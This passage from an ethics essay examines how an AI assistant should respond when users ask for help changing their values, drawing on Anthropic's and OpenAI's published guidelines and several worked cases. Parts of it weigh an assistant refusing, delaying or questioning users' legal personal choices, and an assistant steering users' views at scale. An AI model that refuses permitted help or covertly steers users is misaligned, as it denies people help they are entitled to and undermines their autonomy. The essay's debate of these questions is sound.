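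An informative assistant would tell the lawyer what teachers earn and then write her applications. This still defers to her, only with more information, and it assumes that her values are settled even though she has just said she wants to change them. An interpretive assistant might ask which days at work she remembers with pleasure, and whether anyone was watching on those days. A deliberative assistant would argue with her about whether status is worth caring about.

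The Emanuels preferred the deliberative model, partly because they thought autonomy requires people to examine their values rather than just act on them. But they confined the doctor's persuasion to values that bear on health, and a general-purpose assistant has no such boundary. A patient can also learn what her doctor is like and find another. The interpretive model seems a safer default for an assistant, with deliberation for users who ask for an argument. But the Emanuels noticed that a doctor following the interpretive model may impose his values on a patient while believing that he is only describing hers. This could easily happen with an assistant too, since in the study by Rahman and colleagues, chatbots told to act as neutral thinking partners still temporarily shifted people's priorities.

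A sharper complaint is that questioning is disguised paternalism. People rarely ask a woman who wants to be more ambitious whether the wish is truly hers, but they do ask people who want to be less ambitious, more religious or content at home. Asking "Are you sure?" also suggests doubt, and if the assistant helps only after a satisfactory answer, it is making the user pass a test.

Much of this complaint is right, and it suggests how to ask fairly. The assistant should give some help in the same message as the question, so that the user doesn't have to answer before getting any. It should let the user decline to answer. It should also ask the same question of someone who wants the opposite change. If it asks the unbeliever whether her spouse is pressing her to believe, it should ask a believer who wants to lose his faith whether his new girlfriend is pressing him to leave. An assistant that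 meets these conditions isn't overruling anyone, but it may still be annoying, so it should ask only one good question.

Asking questions can also reveal nothing. A person under pressure may give the answer they have learned to give, and the assistant can't check a typed reply, so it should be cautious about what it concludes from a reassuring answer. But asking is still worth a minute of the person's time, because people sometimes notice their own hesitation or mention a deadline that somebody else has set.

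### When to resist

An assistant could be justified in declining to help with a change that would harm other people, destroy the user's capacity to reconsider, or complete someone's oppression. Each of these reasons applies only if helping would make the assistant's developer partly responsible for the result. Someone could doubt this because the user does the changing, but a helper's responsibility grows with its share of the work. Nobody blames a shop for selling running shoes to someone whose marathon training then strains their marriage, but an assistant that coaches a user every day for a year contributes much more than the shop does.

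The objection to resisting harmful changes is that feelings themselves don't hurt anyone. A surgeon has to lose some of her horror at cutting people open, and her patients benefit. A manager who feels no guilt might still treat his staff well out of habit or fear of a tribunal. Losing a feeling puts others at risk only if that feeling was keeping the person from harming them. The assistant usually has to ask to find out whether it was, so resistance on this ground tends to begin with questions.

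The classic version of the argument about reconsidering is in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which holds that people aren't free to sell themselves into slavery, because the sale would end the freedom that was the reason for respecting their choices. The same objection would apply to persuasion that left someone unable to doubt their new values. Many good commitments, such as taking monastic vows or having children, also rule out other options, but a monk who can't easily leave can still think he made a mistake. If the objection is only to losing the ability to reconsider, none of the six requests is objectionable because of its aim, though some ways of carrying them out would be.

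Help completes an oppression when it removes the last resistance to it. If the woman stops wanting a career, her family will face no more opposition to the ban. But if the assistant refuses to help, she is left with both the ban and the longing, and she suffers so that the assistant can avoid complicity. This rules out a flat refusal, but the assistant could still help with her misery while declining to teach her that the ban is right.

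This ground for resisting is also the easiest to abuse, because some people regard conversion, motherhood or leaving a legal career as forms of oppression. One protection is for the assistant to resist only for reasons that it can give to the user and that the user could dispute with facts. For example, it could object that nobody has found a method that works, but not that "people like you don't really want this."

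### One assistant, millions of users

Friends who advise people on how to live make different mistakes. Suppose a million people each ask a different friend whether to care less about status, and each friend leans for or against ambition at random by about 1 point. The leans mostly cancel, so their average is typically around 1/√1,000,000, or 0.001 points. Real friends share a culture, so their leans cancel less than this. If a single assistant with a lean of 1 point advises all million people, nothing cancels and the average is 1 point.

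In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic's assistant Claude should behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) warn that an assistant that nudges people towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same, and could make everyone's views more alike. They also suggest treating each reply as a policy, since many people send similar messages. The assistant can imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and choose the best reply for all of them.

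An assistant could also affect millions of people by keeping them as they are. In *The Intercepted Self*, Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025) treat a person's preferences as the product of relationships and habits that continually shape them. They say a predictive assistant could keep feeding people's existing preferences, which makes people easier to predict and makes it harder for them to realise that they want something else. Or it could learn to exploit how changeable people are in order to keep them engaged. They suspect that commercial incentives would favour a mixture of the two. They also discuss a definition of a good assistant as one that acts within its user's expectations and avoids surprising them. Ten years of the lawyer's emails would not predict her request, so an assistant built to that definition would be slow to take it seriously.

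Questioning also has effects at this scale. If 100,000 people ask for help changing their values, and a standard question leads one in twenty of them to drop the idea, it prevents 5,000 changes, some of which would have been mistakes. Nobody would see a pattern, because each person would think they had simply reconsidered. Deferring has large effects too. If a popular video persuades a million viewers that they should want more discipline, an assistant that helps them all makes the fashion last.

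The unbeliever is one person asking for help with her own life, and she shouldn't get worse help because other people are asking too. Scale is a reason to be careful about which way an assistant leans, but a weak reason to refuse anyone. It is also a reason for the assistant to ask questions that a user can take to her own friends, rather than make recommendations that she can only accept or reject. Scale also gives developers a reason to count outcomes across many users, which no friend could do. A company could check whether its assistant helps people into religions as readily as out of them, without reading any one person's messages closely.

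### What developers tell their assistants

Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should respect a user's right to make decisions about their own life. If someone wants to do something legal but very dangerous, Claude may express concern but should accept that the choice is theirs. It should also care about users' long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. Askell and colleagues apply a higher standard to what an assistant does unprompted than to what it does on request. This supports helping a user who asks to become a runner, and opposes trying to turn users into runners when they haven't asked. If Claude declines part of a task, it should say so rather than quietly do the work badly.

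This guidance gives fairly clear support to the runner and the lawyer. It doesn't settle whose idea of flourishing counts when a person wants to change their own. The same gap affects the rule that permits reliance a person would endorse on reflection. The constitution's example is a user who wants a piece of code but doesn't want to learn to write it. The situation is different if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities, and a request for value change seems closer to this. The assistant should therefore aim for the runner to no longer need it by spring. But if he comes to love his morning chats more than his runs, he may later endorse, on reflection, a reliance he would have disliked at the start.

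The constitution allows the assistant to influence people through evidence, demonstrations, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. It defines deception partly by the lack of consent, but its definition of manipulation, as influence by illegitimate means that bypass a person's rational agency, doesn't mention consent. A runner could apparently ask for false praise, since the honesty rules exempt statements that both sides know to be a performance. It is much less clear whether he could agree to hidden influence.

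OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) forbids a model to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, whether by manipulation, hiding relevant facts or selective emphasis. OpenAI says the aim is "to assist humanity, not to shape it". But if a user writes that taxes are bad and asks the model to change their mind, the recommended answer argues for taxes, and OpenAI counts a polite refusal as a fault. By the same reasoning, a model that helps the runner talk himself into running is following his agenda. The rule against covertly pursuing goals also makes an exception for disclosure and consent, but OpenAI separately promises not to let its models be used for manipulation, so it is unclear what a model should do when someone asks to be manipulated.

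OpenAI also has a rule that if a conversation seems to be going against a user's long-term goals, the model should briefly say so, then respect the user's decision once they understand the concern. In one example, a user who is sick of missing promotions asks for a resignation letter to hand in tomorrow. In the recommended answer, the model holds off on writing it and mentions that the user had been saving for a home and wanted a stable income. But a user who asks whether to break up with her boyfriend should be told that only she can decide.

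The good advice in the resignation example could also lock users into their old goals. Under this rule, an assistant that remembers the lawyer's ten years of wanting a partnership would remind her of that goal whenever she took a step towards teaching, even though she has asked for help giving it up. OpenAI could fix this by having the assistant treat a considered request to change values as a newer statement of the user's long-term goals, and mention the old ones at most once.

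OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that if models obeyed only the instructions they judged good for society, the company would be deciding moral questions for an enormous number of people. Its example is a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan without first asking the user to justify the business. This leans towards deferring and limits questioning, since the model may ask what the user wants but shouldn't ask for a moral justification.

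The rules keep changing. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an August 2026 revision that dealt mainly with teenagers, false premises in users' questions, and being clear about what a model can and can't do. The notes list no change to the rules on steering. Both companies also warn that their models don't always behave as the documents describe.

### The runner and the lawyer

Under all three positions, the assistant would help a runner who wants to enjoy running. If it defers, it sends him some ideas today. If it questions, it sends the same ideas and asks what he would count as enjoying a run, and whether swimming would do instead. Even an assistant inclined to resist would accept his aim and rule out only methods such as shame. The answer would be different if his doctor had found a heart problem, because he would then be learning to love running when he ought to stop.

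The three positions differ on the lawyer's request only over how quickly to act. Suppose she also wants a resignation letter tonight. A deferring assistant writes it, while a resisting one might refuse because she could permanently lose her seniority. The assistant should probably write the letter, suggest that she wait until morning to send it, and ask what happened today. If the firm passed her over for promotion this afternoon, she may be resigning out of the same concern with status that she wants to lose. If she has been taking evening classes since January and has enough savings for a year, the assistant has little reason to question her further.

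The three agree on everything short of resigning. She can spend a day in a school, talk to a friend who left the profession, and leave one committee that she joined only to be seen on it. None of these commits her to anything, and she will learn more from them than from a long conversation about her values.

### The unbeliever

Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant to help her come to believe in her spouse's religion. A deferring assistant would explain how to begin practising it, and would leave out the case against it if she asked it to. A questioning assistant would ask whether she would still want the faith if her spouse didn't mind. The argument for resisting is that practice could make her believe even if there is no God, so the assistant would be helping her to judge a question of fact less reliably.

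That argument justifies a warning but hardly a refusal. She is free to attend services without an assistant's approval, and many thoughtful people hold those beliefs. The assistant should give the warning once, plainly, and then help. Both developers' rules allow it to leave out further objections. When a user says they don't want to hear both sides, OpenAI lets the model drop its usual balance for that conversation. Askell and colleagues allow Claude to explain the meaning of a tarot card without discussing whether tarot works, as long as the user can still ask, and explaining a prayer seems no different. If she later asks directly whether the objections to belief are any good, the assistant should answer frankly.

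Two facts would change this. If her spouse has threatened to leave unless she converts, the assistant should talk about the threat before the catechism. If the group makes members cut off friends who don't belong, she could lose the ability to reconsider, and the assistant should say so and encourage her to keep those friends. It should be just as ready to say this to someone joining a strict political movement.

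### The woman whose family bars her from working

If a woman whose family forbids her to have a career asks an assistant to help her stop wanting one, an assistant that defers would help her. One that questions would ask what she would want if the ban ended. One that resists would decline to weaken the desire, because losing it would complete the family's effort to keep her from a career.

The case for resisting is stronger when we consider many conversations rather than one. If an assistant reliably made women content with such bans, families would find the bans easier to keep, and some might recommend the assistant to their daughters. But this woman didn't create that problem, and keeping her unhappy is not a good way to solve it. The assistant should still help ease her longing, without telling her that the ban is fair.

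The assistant can also be frank about the family's ban on her working. By default, OpenAI has its models lay out the considerations on moral questions without taking a side, except on fundamental human rights violations. Its examples of these are slavery and genocide, so it isn't clear that a family's rule qualifies. Still, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes a right to work, and telling an adult that her family has no right to stop her from working informs her more than it steers her.

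On all three positions, the assistant should first check that it is safe to talk, then offer to look for ways round the ban. The most important fact is who is writing. If a brother typed the message, or is reading over her shoulder, the assistant can't take the request as her own wish, and the argument for deferring fails. The next most important is whether the ban could end soon. If she is moving out in June, she needs help getting through the spring, and it would be a pity for her to give up the ambition just before she could act on it.

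### The man who wants to lose his attraction to men

The three positions differ less in this man's case than one might expect. No known method works reliably, so even a deferring assistant can't give him what he asked for, and it can respect his decision without pretending otherwise. Under all three positions, the assistant would tell him so, decline to write a programme, and offer other help.

The agreement would end if someone found a safe method that worked, because people who favor resisting the request could still object that using it would complete an oppression. No one has found such a method as of 2026, so an assistant doesn't have to settle that disagreement now.

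His age could change the answer. In December 2025, OpenAI added rules for users aged 13 to 17 under which models should encourage them to involve parents or other trusted adults when there is a credible risk. If he is fifteen and his parents are demanding that he change, the model should suggest a trusted adult other than his parents.

### The manager who wants to stop feeling guilty

Suppose the manager writes that he let two people go in March and berated a trainee in front of the team last week. He lies awake over both and wants the guilt to stop. The assistant could defer and help him feel better, at some risk to his staff, or resist and tell him that a decent person would feel guilty, at some risk to his health. Neither reply takes account of how different the two incidents are.

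Suppose 1,000 managers send this message, of whom 800 feel guilty about fair decisions and 200 about things they should stop doing. Refusing would leave the 800 without help, while reassuring everyone would let down the people who work for the 200. Asking what happened would work for most of both groups, although some of the 200 will describe their conduct too kindly. Askell and colleagues compare Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but follows the safety codes that protect others. Here, that would mean easing guilt that has no purpose while leaving the manager able to notice when he has hurt someone.

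A reply along these lines would do it:

> I can help with this, but I'd treat the two things separately. If the March cuts had to happen and you were honest with the people who lost their jobs, going over it every night isn't helping them. We could write down what you could have changed and what you couldn't, and then work on letting it go. With the trainee, I'd start with an apology, made in front of the same people if the trainee is comfortable with that. Guilt about something like that often eases once you've put it right. I won't try to help you stop noticing when you've hurt someone, because that would harm your team and you might never find out. Was last week unusual for you, or has it happened before? If you've been sleeping badly for weeks, I'd suggest seeing a doctor too.

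The question near the end matters most. If last week was unusual, an apology and some sleep may be all he needs. If it happens every month, his guilt reflects a real problem, and the assistant should help him change how he treats people before addressing how he feels. If he says that he apologised long ago and still can't forgive himself, the assistant can reassure him much more freely.

He might also benefit from talking to somebody who knows him. Schiller and colleagues note that people value chatbots partly because chatbots don't judge. Shame is painful, but it involves seeing oneself as another person does, which the researchers think helps make people who they are. A manager who talks to a chatbot after every bad day may feel better without learning how the trainee sees him.

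### Alice and the fast food

Deferring to Alice gives no clear answer, because she has made two conflicting requests and both are hers. Under OpenAI's general rule for conflicting instructions, a later message from the same person replaces an earlier one. Taken literally, this means the assistant orders the food, and nobody could ever use an assistant to bind themselves. But a person who says "refuse me later, even if I ask" is trying to make an exception to that rule, and under the *Model Spec*, models should also respect the spirit of instructions.

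A questioning assistant would remind her of the rule before ordering, and a resisting one would refuse to order until morning. If she agreed to a waiting period when she set the rule, all three kinds of assistant should keep to it. Otherwise, the assistant should remind her once and then place the order.

The answer probably depends most on what Alice means by unhealthy food. If she means burgers, she was looking after herself when she gave the earlier instruction. If over the past year she has come to include bread, then fruit, then anything she hasn't weighed, that instruction may have come from an eating disorder, and her request for fast food could be a healthy change. In that case, the assistant should order the food, stop enforcing the rule, and gently ask how she has been eating.
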